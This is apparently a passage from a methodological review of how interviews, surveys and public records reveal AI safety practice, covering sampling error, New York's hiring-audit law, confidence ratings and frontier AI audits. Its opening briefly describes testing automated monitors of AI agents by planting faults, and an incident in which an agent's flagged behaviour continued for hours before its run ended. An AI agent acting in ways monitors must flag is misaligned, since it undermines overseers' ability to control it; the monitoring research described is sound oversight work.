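Tests can reveal some of what these accounts would miss. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has inserted faults into records of agents' work to see which ones the automated monitoring tools of Anthropic and OpenAI would catch. Kaur and colleagues similarly hid errors in a dataset and watched data scientists look for them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo has a professional interest in such testing, but Anthropic has also acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review.

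Records can also correct people's memories of an incident. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. A reviewer might accurately recall responding almost immediately but not mention how long the agent kept running.

Interviews remain useful for studying the decisions that people make themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at frontier companies still set the overall direction of research and authorise major steps such as releasing a model. An interviewer could ask them what evidence they saw, who objected and whether they had time to check an agent's work. Anyone who saw only a summary written by another agent could not say what it had left out.

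## How interview accounts compare with surveys, repeat interviews and public records

Fairness specialists, engineers, red teamers and auditors have told interviewers much the same thing, that people who want to prevent harm lack the time or authority to do it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the same errors affect most of the interviews.

### Which way the errors push

Six sources of error are especially likely in this kind of research. Their direction is easier to work out than their size.

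| Source of error | Probable effect on the findings |
|---|---|
| Volunteers already care about the problem | Staff look more concerned than they are, and obstacles to their work look more common |
| Employers control access | Practice looks better |
| Confidentiality agreements | Serious incidents go missing, so practice looks better |
| Social desirability bias | The speaker's own conduct looks better |
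| Complaint as a professional habit | The employer's conduct looks worse |
| Faulty memory | Dramatic events look more common and routine lapses rarer |

When recruiting for their 2019 study of fairness, Holstein and colleagues emailed contacts at more than 30 companies and asked them to pass the invitation on. The contacts often declined to be interviewed themselves. Some feared that the press would find out which company they worked for, and some worried about giving away trade secrets. Others distrusted researchers, who they said had gained from criticising companies' products in public without helping to improve them. Holstein's team promised to destroy the recordings after transcription and to let interviewees review their quotations. These promises probably persuaded some nervous people to talk, but reviewing quotations also lets interviewees withdraw their most revealing remarks.

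Referrals also make a sample less varied, because people tend to pass an invitation to colleagues who share their interests. Five interviewees found through one enthusiast may add little to what the enthusiast said.

Social desirability bias and the habit of complaint often reinforce each other. For example, practitioners who say a manager ignored their warning make themselves look good while complaining about their employer. Researchers seldom interview both the practitioner and the manager, whose memories may differ. The bank's fairness specialist might sincerely remember giving a clear, early warning about the loan model, while the manager remembers a vague remark the day before launch.

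Statements that make the speaker look worse are more credible. For example, most of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed admitted that they had not tested their models against attack, although they could easily have claimed otherwise.

### What talk can show about conduct

Even honest interviewees may describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a particular situation from what they say. They are sociologists writing about interviews and surveys in general, and their examples come from outside the technology industry.

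In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds and were turned away once. When LaPiere asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. The comparison is imperfect because the couple had arrived with LaPiere, while the later question was about a stranger.

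Pager and Quillian found in 2005 that employers behaved worse than they said they would, whereas LaPiere's businesses had behaved better. Employers' answers to a survey about a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record implied that 61.7% would call him back. When such applicants applied, the rate was 14.7%. Because the gap can go in either direction, researchers can't adjust people's answers by a standard amount.

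Jerolmack and Khan do not conclude that the respondents were lying. They cite a 1958 article by Dean and Whyte about a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she can't afford while shopping with a friend she competes with. Dean and Whyte saw no point in asking which was her real attitude, because both the opinion and the purchase depended on the situation. A better interview question would not have revealed a truer attitude. An engineer at the bank could likewise tell an interviewer that fairness matters, mean it, and skip the fairness test when a launch is two days away.

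Reports about the past can be wrong too. Dean watched factory workers and found that they exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. He thought they had unconsciously reported how often they pictured themselves going, or how often it was appropriate to go, instead. An engineer asked how often the team checks its training data could easily do the same.

Jerolmack and Khan still see uses for interviews, which can reveal what people want and expect and help to reconstruct events that nobody observed. Researchers can also rely on people's accounts of their behaviour where earlier studies have shown that such accounts predict what people do, as with voting. In other cases, Jerolmack and Khan argue that researchers should make clear that they are analysing what people say they do.

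Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied that asking whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow. Both had used interviews more than any other method, so they were defending their own practice. They value interviews for showing how people classify the world, what they imagine to be possible and how they feel about it. They also point out that watching people does not by itself explain why they act as they do. An observer who sees the bank's engineers skip a test may not know that a director in another city has cut the budget for it.

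Interviews also make planned comparisons easier than observation does. Lamont interviewed French and American men with matching education and occupations to study how they judged other people. Researchers who observe workplaces usually see one or two organisations and whoever happens to be there. Passi spent months inside one company and learned a great deal about it, but could not tell which of its habits were unusual.

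Lamont and Swidler accept that interviewees can give inaccurate answers, and that the inaccuracies can differ between groups. They cite research in Africa in which women exaggerated their poverty and men exaggerated their wealth, so comparing their answers would have been misleading. Similarly, if fairness specialists exaggerate neglect and managers exaggerate diligence, comparing their answers would overstate the difference between the two groups' experiences.

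The argument continued for years, and Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, summarises one reply as the view that talk is itself a kind of action. This view fits fairness specialists well, because they spend much of their time persuading colleagues. But a specialist's interview account of a meeting may differ from what they said in it.

How well interviews show what AI safety practitioners do depends heavily on the questions. "Would your team delay a launch over a fairness problem?" asks people to predict their own behavior, and such predictions proved unreliable in Pager and Quillian's survey. "What happened the last time someone proposed a delay?" asks about an event that involved other people and probably left emails behind, so someone could check the answer. Holstein and colleagues asked about particular episodes like this. It is harder to infer what people do from what they say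 they want. When researchers watched practitioners use fairness toolkits, most copied the example code despite saying they would want expert advice.

### What a small sample can miss

Suppose that a share p of all practitioners have seen a certain practice, such as a manager ordering a red team to stop. If a researcher interviews n practitioners chosen at random, the chance that none of them has seen it is:

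(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.10 and n = 27, the average number of interviewees in the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, this is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. The table compares that average with two studies, one on user audits with 12 interviewees and Google's study of data problems with 53.

| Share who have seen the practice | Missed by 12 interviews | Missed by 27 interviews | Missed by 53 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
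| 10% | 28% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 54% | 25% | 7% |
| 1% | 89% | 76% | 59% |

An average study will therefore probably find anything that a tenth of practitioners have seen, but usually miss something only one in a hundred has seen. Some of the most serious failures, such as a company hiding a dangerous test result, may well be that rare.

These figures assume that everyone who has seen the practice mentions it. If only half of them do, p is effectively halved, and the chance that none of 27 interviewees mentions a practice that 10% of practitioners have seen rises from 6% to 25%.

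The formula also holds only if interviewees are independent, but colleagues often share the same experience. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 10 companies. If 10% of individuals follow a practice, 35 random interviews have less than a 3% chance of missing it. When the practice is company-wide, such as a rule that lets the fairness team stop a launch, the number of companies matters more. If 10% of companies have such a rule, there is about a 35% chance that none of 10 randomly chosen companies will have it.

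Small samples are worse still at showing how common something is. In the study of red teaming in China by Ren and colleagues, 11 of 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. That is 73%. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that fit such a result reasonably well:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

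Here p̂ is the share in the sample (0.733), n is 15, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.861 ± 0.258) ÷ 1.256, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 89%.

Even this wide range would apply only if the 15 were a random sample of red teamers, but Ren and colleagues found their participants through social media and referrals. They interviewed 17 people, but several of their breakdowns add up to 15. Including the other two would put the share between 11 of 17 (65%) and 13 of 17 (76%).

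A survey can reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. In the 2019 survey, about 168 people answered a question on whether their team had found possible fairness problems, and 49% said yes. If the sample were random, the uncertainty interval around that figure would be about 42% to 56%. But Holstein and colleagues recruited for the survey much as they had for the interviews, by emailing contacts at more than 40 companies and asking them to forward the survey. They also posted it in online groups. The survey therefore probably had some of the same bias towards people who already cared about fairness.

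More responses do not correct for bias in who answers a survey. Suppose 20% of teams test for fairness, and people on those teams are three times as likely to answer a survey about it. For every 100 teams, the 20 that test count as 60 and the other 80 count as 80, so the survey will put the share at about 60/140, or 43%. A survey of 10,000 people would give the same wrong answer as a survey of 200, but it would look more precise.

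Interviews are much better at showing that something happens than at showing how often it happens. One truthful account is enough to establish that a manager has stopped a red team. It also gives later researchers something specific to ask about in a survey or look for in company records.

### Signs of change since 2019

Later interviewees may sound better informed than earlier ones because practitioners have changed or because researchers are talking to different people. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues report that many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In more recent studies, practitioners could often explain why these mattered, even if they had no responsible AI role. Researchers also began to interview people in jobs that barely appeared in the early studies, such as responsible AI engineers, ethics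 specialists and policy analysts.

The new jobs could make awareness seem to rise faster than it has. Suppose that 60% of specialists and 20% of other staff consider fairness a priority, and that neither figure changes. In a sample with 10% specialists, 24% of people will consider fairness a priority. If a later sample has 40% specialists, that share will rise to 36%.

Findings also vary by location. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness in studies of European practitioners, who often mentioned the European Union's data protection law. Several studies in Asia found technically trained staff who were enthusiastic about progress and gave less weight to its risks. A difference between two years' results could therefore reflect where the researchers recruited.

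The seniority of the people questioned could also explain why some surveys suggest more progress than earlier studies did. One survey cited as evidence of progress, by Bughin in 2024, questioned more than 1,000 top executives in the United States and Europe, who broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI. Many of the earlier studies questioned engineers, who may know less about company policy and have less reason to defend it. Bughin also found that companies still struggled to put published guidelines into practice.

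The best way to rule out different recruitment as the reason for a change in findings is to interview the same people again. Vaast did this with 26 practitioners, in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work.

Other things could explain why the interviewees reported more discussion of ethics in the second round. All 26 were three years further into their careers, and some may have moved into jobs where they heard more about ethics. The first interview may also have made them pay more attention to it. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and put the risks of AI in the news, so people could have noticed more discussion of ethics without any change in how their own team tested a model. Because the study followed the same people, it also could not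 include anyone who joined the industry after 2020.

In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues surveyed practitioners and compared the answers with those from the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues. A larger share of the 2024 respondents saw fairness as an important concern. Oldfield and colleagues interpreted this as "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness", but acknowledged that the two surveys differed in design and recruitment. Because the recruitment methods differed, we can't tell how much of the increase reflects a real change among practitioners.

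Several recent interview studies asked practitioners whether they had become more aware over the years, and many said they had. This is weaker evidence because most people learn more about their field over time, so practitioners could have said the same in any year. They may also underestimate how much they used to know.

A real increase in awareness is still the most likely explanation, because these studies have different weaknesses. For example, a change of sample could explain Oldfield's result but not Vaast's. The growth in formal roles is easier to trust than the growth in awareness, because an interviewee has little reason to invent a job title or a testing procedure, and a colleague could contradict them. The size of the change is unknown. Neither trend shows that products have become safer, because a company can appoint a fairness specialist and then ignore their advice.

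### Surveys that rank values differently

Surveys have produced conflicting results about what practitioners care about most. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners ranked different aspects of responsible AI.

| Survey | Ranked first | Fairness and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2022 | Privacy | Among the higher priorities |
| Khan and colleagues, 2023 | Privacy | Among the higher priorities |
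| Pant and colleagues, 2024 | Privacy | Below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility |
| Olson and colleagues, 2025 | Privacy | Below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility |

In date order, the surveys suggest that practitioners came to care less about fairness, while Oldfield's comparison suggests the opposite for roughly the same period. Both could be correct, since fairness could become more important to practitioners and still fall in the ranking if reliability and safety gained more. But all four research teams acknowledged that their results depended on whom they asked and in what setting, and four separate samples are too few to establish a trend.

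Privacy came first in every survey despite these differences, so that result is more convincing. The reviewers attribute it to the influence of privacy law. Practitioners may also recognise privacy as a duty more easily because companies had to follow rules on personal data before most of them had a policy on AI.

Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of Americans and a group of online workers. The public gave more weight than practitioners to transparency, accountability and privacy. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. A company that relies only on its staff's judgment could therefore overlook things its customers care about.

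None of these rankings shows what practitioners do when two values conflict. The bank's engineers might rank fairness above accuracy in a questionnaire and still release the more accurate model, because their manager rewards accuracy. Comparing the models they considered with the one they released would provide better evidence.

### Employers' websites in New York

Local Law 144, New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring tools, allows a rare comparison between interviews and public records. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). That autumn, while Groves and colleagues were interviewing auditors, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for the documents the law requires, and *Null Compliance* reports what they found.

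The students acted as job-seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers drew the 391 employers mainly from those that hired the university's graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit report.

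*Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions about missing documents said the law did not apply to them. This supports what auditors told Groves and colleagues about employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, but it does not show that any of the 23 decided wrongly. The replies also turned up two audit reports that the students had missed. One employer said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit report.

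The published results also fit auditors' accounts of their clients. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and some believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to someone who wanted to sue the employer, whereas a year of fines for not publishing, at $1,500 a day, would come to $547,500. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, but they could not establish why.

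The public records are consistent with the auditors' account but don't prove it. The auditors were talking about whole tools, and a single tool has many impact ratios. Some employers had published the same report as the company that sold them the tool, which left 13 different reports with an average of about 30 ratios each. The nine low ratios could have come from anywhere between one and nine of these reports. Employers had also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were very small, as the city's rules allow.

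The two studies are also not fully independent. The researchers describe them as companion studies and were probably looking for similar problems in both. But the students were reading websites, so they could not have repeated an auditor's exaggeration.

### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, so it has a reason to stress the risks of breaking the law, but the assessment comes from the comptroller.

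The city relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. The comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's general helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because most of the test complaints didn't reach the department and job-seekers often couldn't know whether an employer was using a tool.

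The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Some could belong to the same company, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The department had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

These findings fill a gap in the auditors' accounts, which mostly blamed the wording of the law and the conduct of employers and sellers. The auditors gave their interviews in the first seven months of enforcement, too early to know how the department would perform. Some of the 17 possible violations also concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, or the independence of the auditor. Auditors had described such risks to Groves and colleagues, but the comptroller's staff could read the published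 audits and judge their quality for themselves.

The study of employers' websites stated that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that offers these audits. If the department lacked the power, the city council would have to change the law to fix the problem, but if it already had the power, more staff and better procedures might be enough.

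Public records also have selection problems. The department took its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, and every company on those lists had published an audit. The review therefore covered only the department's checks on companies that had at least tried to comply. It left out employers that should have published an audit but did not, the group that worried the auditors most.

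The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to check each year whether employers had renewed their audits and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Enforcement may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a more aggressive approach, though it covers the department's work in general. The comptroller's figures end in June 2025, so finding out whether enforcement of this law has changed would require a new check of employers' websites and the department's case files.

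## How much weight the evidence should carry in policy and company process

A regulator might hear from fairness specialists that banks cut safety checks short to meet launch dates, and consider requiring every bank to finish its checks four weeks before a launch. It should first ask whether banks do cut checks short, why, how many do, and whether the rule would stop them. Interviews help much more with some of these questions than with others.

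### What interviews can answer

| Question | What an interview study contributes | What else a decision-maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the problem exist? | A first-hand account of a case | A record of that case, or a second witness |
| How does it come about? | The steps, as the people involved saw them | Accounts from the other side of the decision, or observation |
| How common is it? | Very little | A random sample of companies, or records that cover all of them |
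| Would a given rule fix it? | Reasons why the rule might fail | A comparison of teams with and without the rule |

Interviews can show that a problem exists, and they are good at tracing its causes, because the interviewer can ask what happened at each step of a single launch. But interviewees can describe only what they saw. A specialist may know that a manager cancelled a test, but not that a director had already promised investors a launch date.

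Small samples of volunteers can't show how common a problem is or whether a remedy works. Someone who says a checklist helped can't know how the project would have gone without it. Deng and colleagues found that only two of the papers they reviewed used controlled experiments. They argue that researchers have documented the main problems well enough to start building remedies and testing them in companies.

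Interviews can show why a rule would fail more easily than they can prove it would work. New York's auditors explained that the sellers of hiring tools often held the data an audit needed, yet the city's law gave sellers no duties. A few interviews could have revealed this problem before the council passed the law.

How much evidence a decision needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bank could open a confidential line for reporting concerns after hearing a few credible accounts, since the line is cheap and easy to close. A law that may delay every launch by weeks needs evidence that the problem is widespread, and preferably a trial.

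### A method for rating confidence

Health researchers have a method for deciding how far to trust a finding from interviews. GRADE-CERQual (short for "Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research") has been in development since 2010, and its users include panels that write health guidelines. *Health workers’ perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies*, a review of how health workers use mobile technology in primary care, applies it to practitioners' accounts of their tools. The method has four components:

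- **Methodological limitations** are problems in the design or conduct of the studies behind a finding.
- **Coherence** is how clearly and convincingly the finding fits the data in those studies.
- **Adequacy** is how much data there is, and how rich it is.
- **Relevance** is how well the people and settings studied match the question.

In *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to combine the component assessments into an overall confidence rating. Reviewers rate each finding separately. They start from high confidence and describe their concern about each component as very minor, minor, moderate or serious. A serious concern usually lowers confidence by at least one level, to moderate, low or very low. Several smaller concerns can together lower it by one level. Reviewers should not count the same weakness under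 two components or turn the ratings into scores, which would look more precise than the judgements behind them.

Lewin and colleagues give an example from a review of how health workers treat women in childbirth. The finding that some workers used physical force kept its high rating, despite moderate methodological limitations, because 15 studies from ten countries supported it. The finding that workers used bed restraints and mouth gags received a very low rating because it came from two studies with little detail. They stress that a practice with thin data isn't necessarily rare, since few researchers may have looked for it.

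### Three claims about AI safety work

People who study or do AI safety work often say that product deadlines take priority over it, that red teaming comes too late to change the product, and that practitioners distrust automated tools. The evidence for the first claim needs separate ratings for ordinary technology companies and frontier AI companies. The second claim has two parts, that red teaming comes late and that this keeps it from changing the product. Lewin and colleagues advise splitting a finding when the data support some parts better than others.

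| Claim | Concern about methods | Concern about coherence | Concern about adequacy | Concern about relevance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work loses to deadlines at ordinary technology companies | Moderate | Very minor | Very minor | Minor | High |
| Safety work loses to deadlines at frontier AI companies | Serious | Minor | Serious | Very minor | Low |
| Red teaming often starts after developers have built the product | Moderate | Very minor | Serious | Moderate | Low |
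| Red teaming starts too late to change the product | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Very low |
| Practitioners distrust automated tools | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Very low |

These ratings are provisional, because CERQual calls for at least two reviewers who know all the underlying studies well.

The first claim has by far the most support. Research teams with no members in common have reported it for years, and some of them watched staff put client deadlines first. Many papers in the 2026 review describe leaders resisting responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. A stricter reviewer might lower the rating to moderate because so many interviewers asked volunteers about obstacles. The rating for frontier companies is low because the direct evidence comes mainly from a few critics who spoke publicly during disputes with their employers. It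 does not mean that these companies resist deadline pressure better.

The claim that red teaming often begins once developers have finished the product and are about to release it relies heavily on one study in China, by Ren and colleagues. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides some documentary support from elsewhere. It reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. These were external evaluations, so they do not show when Anthropic's own red team began.

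Testing that starts late can still lead to changes. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed, who worked on a fashion company's app, said the team told colleagues where and how to fix the problems it found. Developers can also add a filter or restrict a model's access to other software shortly before release. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question whether the product should exist, which is much harder at that stage. But a regulator who believed that late testing never leads to changes might abolish it, even though it catches faults that developers can still fix.

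The claim about automated tools also comes mainly from the study in China, where most red teamers held back from using the tools available. Much of the 2026 review suggests the opposite. Since 2023, many practitioners have adopted fairness toolkits and praised them for making the work easier to start. Others trust tools too much. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

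A narrower claim, that some red teamers avoid automated tools they consider inaccurate, would deserve somewhat more confidence. The difference matters because distrust and excessive trust need opposite remedies. A company that wrongly assumes its staff distrust tools may promote them to people who need to learn when a tool is wrong.

### Rules built around how people work

Deng and colleagues want regulators to design rules around the way companies actually develop AI. Each requirement should match a stage of development or a decision that somebody already makes, because practitioners often find existing rules too abstract to act on. The researchers also want governments to encourage or require companies to build up the necessary staff, training and internal reviews. They want rules to be easy to revise as the technology changes, and cite the European Union's AI Act, whose annexes regulators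 can update.

Their main worry is symbolic compliance. They cite the legal scholar Edelman, who showed how ambiguous anti-discrimination law led American employers to adopt procedures that satisfied the courts, and Waldman, who later found a similar pattern in privacy law. If a law required the bank to take "reasonable steps" against unfair lending, the bank could likewise set up a fairness committee, and a court might accept it without asking whether the committee had ever changed a loan model.

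To prevent symbolic compliance, Deng and colleagues would require companies to justify trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. This would help a regulator more than another list of documents. But some of their other proposals could produce symbolic compliance. Dedicated roles and internal reviews are the kind of structure that Edelman found employers could adopt without changing their practices, and the value of such roles depends on whether the people in them can change a decision.

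Critics could also object that rules based on current practice will make that practice permanent. If companies usually test just before launch, such a rule would require testing at that point. Practitioners also have a stake in the rules. Auditors gain customers when the law requires audits, and a rule requiring dedicated responsible AI staff would protect the jobs of many participants in these studies. Engineers may call a rule unworkable because it would slow them down.

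These objections are good reasons to choose carefully which parts of an interview to use. Practitioners know better than regulators who holds the data, when a team can still change a model and who approves a launch. They have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. Regulators can use practitioners' knowledge and still require something new. For example, a regulator could learn from engineers that, in the first weeks of a project, teams choose what a model will predict. It could then require banks to record that choice and the alternatives they rejected, even if no bank does so now.

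### Whether there is a single gap

*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a November 2026 paper by Do-Ngoc and Carmel of the University of Bath, disputes an assumption common in this debate, that companies have sound principles and fail to apply them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The participants included technology developers, academics, law enforcement officers, and people from charities and commercial firms. Six came through the researchers' professional contacts and five through referrals.

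Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because people in it usually share a moral purpose, which makes commercial pressure a less obvious explanation for what goes wrong. Participants still disagreed about what responsible behaviour required. One, whose organisation built a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no accounts, stored no IP addresses and included a quick-exit button. Another, an investigator who searched for traffickers online, wanted to link as much personal data as possible and argued that strict data protection hindered the cause. A principle such as "respect privacy" meant different things to these two people, although both wanted to protect victims.

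The researchers identify four points at which an ethical concern can go unaddressed. People may not notice it, or they may decide that something else matters more. They may lack the power to act, or leave the matter to someone else. Or they may act, but the result goes unused. For example, one investigator had little to say when asked about racial profiling, and one developer thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever used the technology. Another participant described tools that no one maintained after staff left.

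This is useful to anyone designing a remedy, because ethics training can help people notice a concern but gives them no budget or authority. It is a less persuasive reason to reject the idea of a gap. A tool that nobody uses still leaves a gap between what its makers intended and what happened, even if the cause varies by project. The study also relies entirely on what participants said. The investigator who said little about profiling may have overlooked the risk or preferred not to discuss it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no survivors of trafficking, and they do not claim that their small, varied sample represents the field.

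### How AI researchers value studies of people

Interview findings have little influence if the people who assess AI systems don't consider them evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral or philosophical questions. The questions covered all kinds of research with human subjects, including experiments and surveys as well as interviews.

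Respondents in every group valued such research more than they practised it. They also rated different ways of studying four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. Those who studied AI's interaction with society rated human methods, such as testing a safeguard with users, more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points smaller. The preference was also smaller for less severe risks and for those further in the future. For a less severe risk further in the future, the statistical model implies that technical researchers slightly preferred the alternatives (0.74 − 0.38 − 0.33 − 0.32 = −0.29).

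Interviewees criticised badly controlled experiments and vague measures of concepts such as trust. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate, but another interviewee said that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the researcher asks the right questions. Among practical obstacles, respondents ranked lack of time first and lack of money second. One had planned a study of people working with AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

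The sample probably makes the field look more favourable to human research than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, along with their own networks and some targeted searches. Industry researchers were under-represented, and at least ten of the 17 interviewees had done human research or something close to it. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, acknowledge that the strongest sceptics may be missing. The survey also had no questions specifically about interviews with practitioners. A researcher might value experiments on how chatbots affect users but see little use in interviewing engineers about deadlines.

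Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", which means including human participants to make research look valid without doing it rigorously. A company could do the same by interviewing a few contented employees and presenting their answers as evidence of a good safety culture.

### Staff interviews in official checks and audits

Public bodies sometimes use interviews when they check AI systems. New York City's consumer department, for example, has agreed to use them more when it enforces the hiring law.

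Official guidance on frontier AI has concentrated on evidence other than interviews. According to Bo and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks for policymakers, calls for records of harm from deepfakes and experiments on manipulation by AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define this. They propose dividing access into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. None of these guarantees that an evaluator can question the developer's staff.

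*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives staff a larger role. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check a frontier company's claims about safety and security. The audit would cover the whole company, because an audit of one well-behaved model could miss a riskier system that only staff use. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the auditor's conclusions than the last.

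| Level | Length | Whom auditors interview | Other evidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and who reports to whom | Company documents and tests of one system | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Release checklists, decision records and repeats of the company's own tests | $1 million or more |
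| 3. High | Several years | All relevant staff | Internal messages about safety and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Staff, at short notice | Tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think the third and fourth cannot currently be achieved.

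Level 1 auditors take most of what the company says at face value, so they cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. At level 2, auditors interview staff about how they make decisions and examine records of those decisions. An auditor might hear from several engineers that a team skips required steps, then check the records for missing approvals. Interviews can also cover matters that nobody wrote down. METR did something similar on a small scale when it compared Anthropic employees' accounts with company data.

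The proposal would create work for several of the organisations whose staff helped write it, including METR and Apollo Research. It also lacks evidence so far that audits make AI safer, since companies have not tried its more demanding levels. But it uses interviews for what they are good for, because an auditor treats a complaint as a reason to look for further evidence.

### A safety review that tests what staff say

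A company can follow the same principle in its own safety reviews. Suppose the bank has launched 40 AI products and updates in two years, and its board wants to know whether safety findings change them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The board hires an interviewer who does not report to the managers responsible for the products. The interviewer speaks to 16 people, including engineers, red teamers, the fairness specialist, managers who approved launches and two people who have left. Each describes their most recent launch, then the last safety finding that changed a product and the last one that did not. Asking for both makes the review less likely to collect only complaints. The interviewer keeps the transcripts and gives the bank only general patterns, unless someone describes an immediate danger to customers. Participants know about this exception before they agree to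 talk.

Several people say that problems found in the last two weeks before a launch don't get fixed. The interviewer turns this into a hypothesis that can be tested against the records: the bank fixes late findings less often than early ones of similar seriousness. A reviewer then examines the issue log for all 40 launches. Checking only the launches that people mentioned could reveal who had talked, and would bias the result toward the hypothesis, because people tend to remember the worst cases.

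| Seriousness | Found in the last two weeks | Fixed before launch | Found earlier | Fixed before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 30 | 9 (30%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Minor | 90 | 9 (10%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All | 120 | 18 (15%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |

The records support what staff said, because the bank fixed far fewer of the serious findings when they came late. The overall difference, 15% against 60%, overstates the effect of timing, since more of the late findings were minor.

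The bank left 21 serious late findings unfixed, which does not yet show that managers behaved badly. The reviewer reads the decision records for these findings. In 12 cases, a manager with the authority to accept the risk did so and gave a reason, which the board can now judge. In the other nine, there is no sign that anyone made a decision. The interviewer can go back to staff and ask what usually happens to such findings, without naming the cases.

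Staff may stop recording late findings in the log if they expect nobody to act on them, which would make the bank look safer. The interviewer therefore asks about concerns that people never logged. The bank can also plant a few known faults in a test version of the loan assistant and see whether reports of them reach the manager who decides on the launch.

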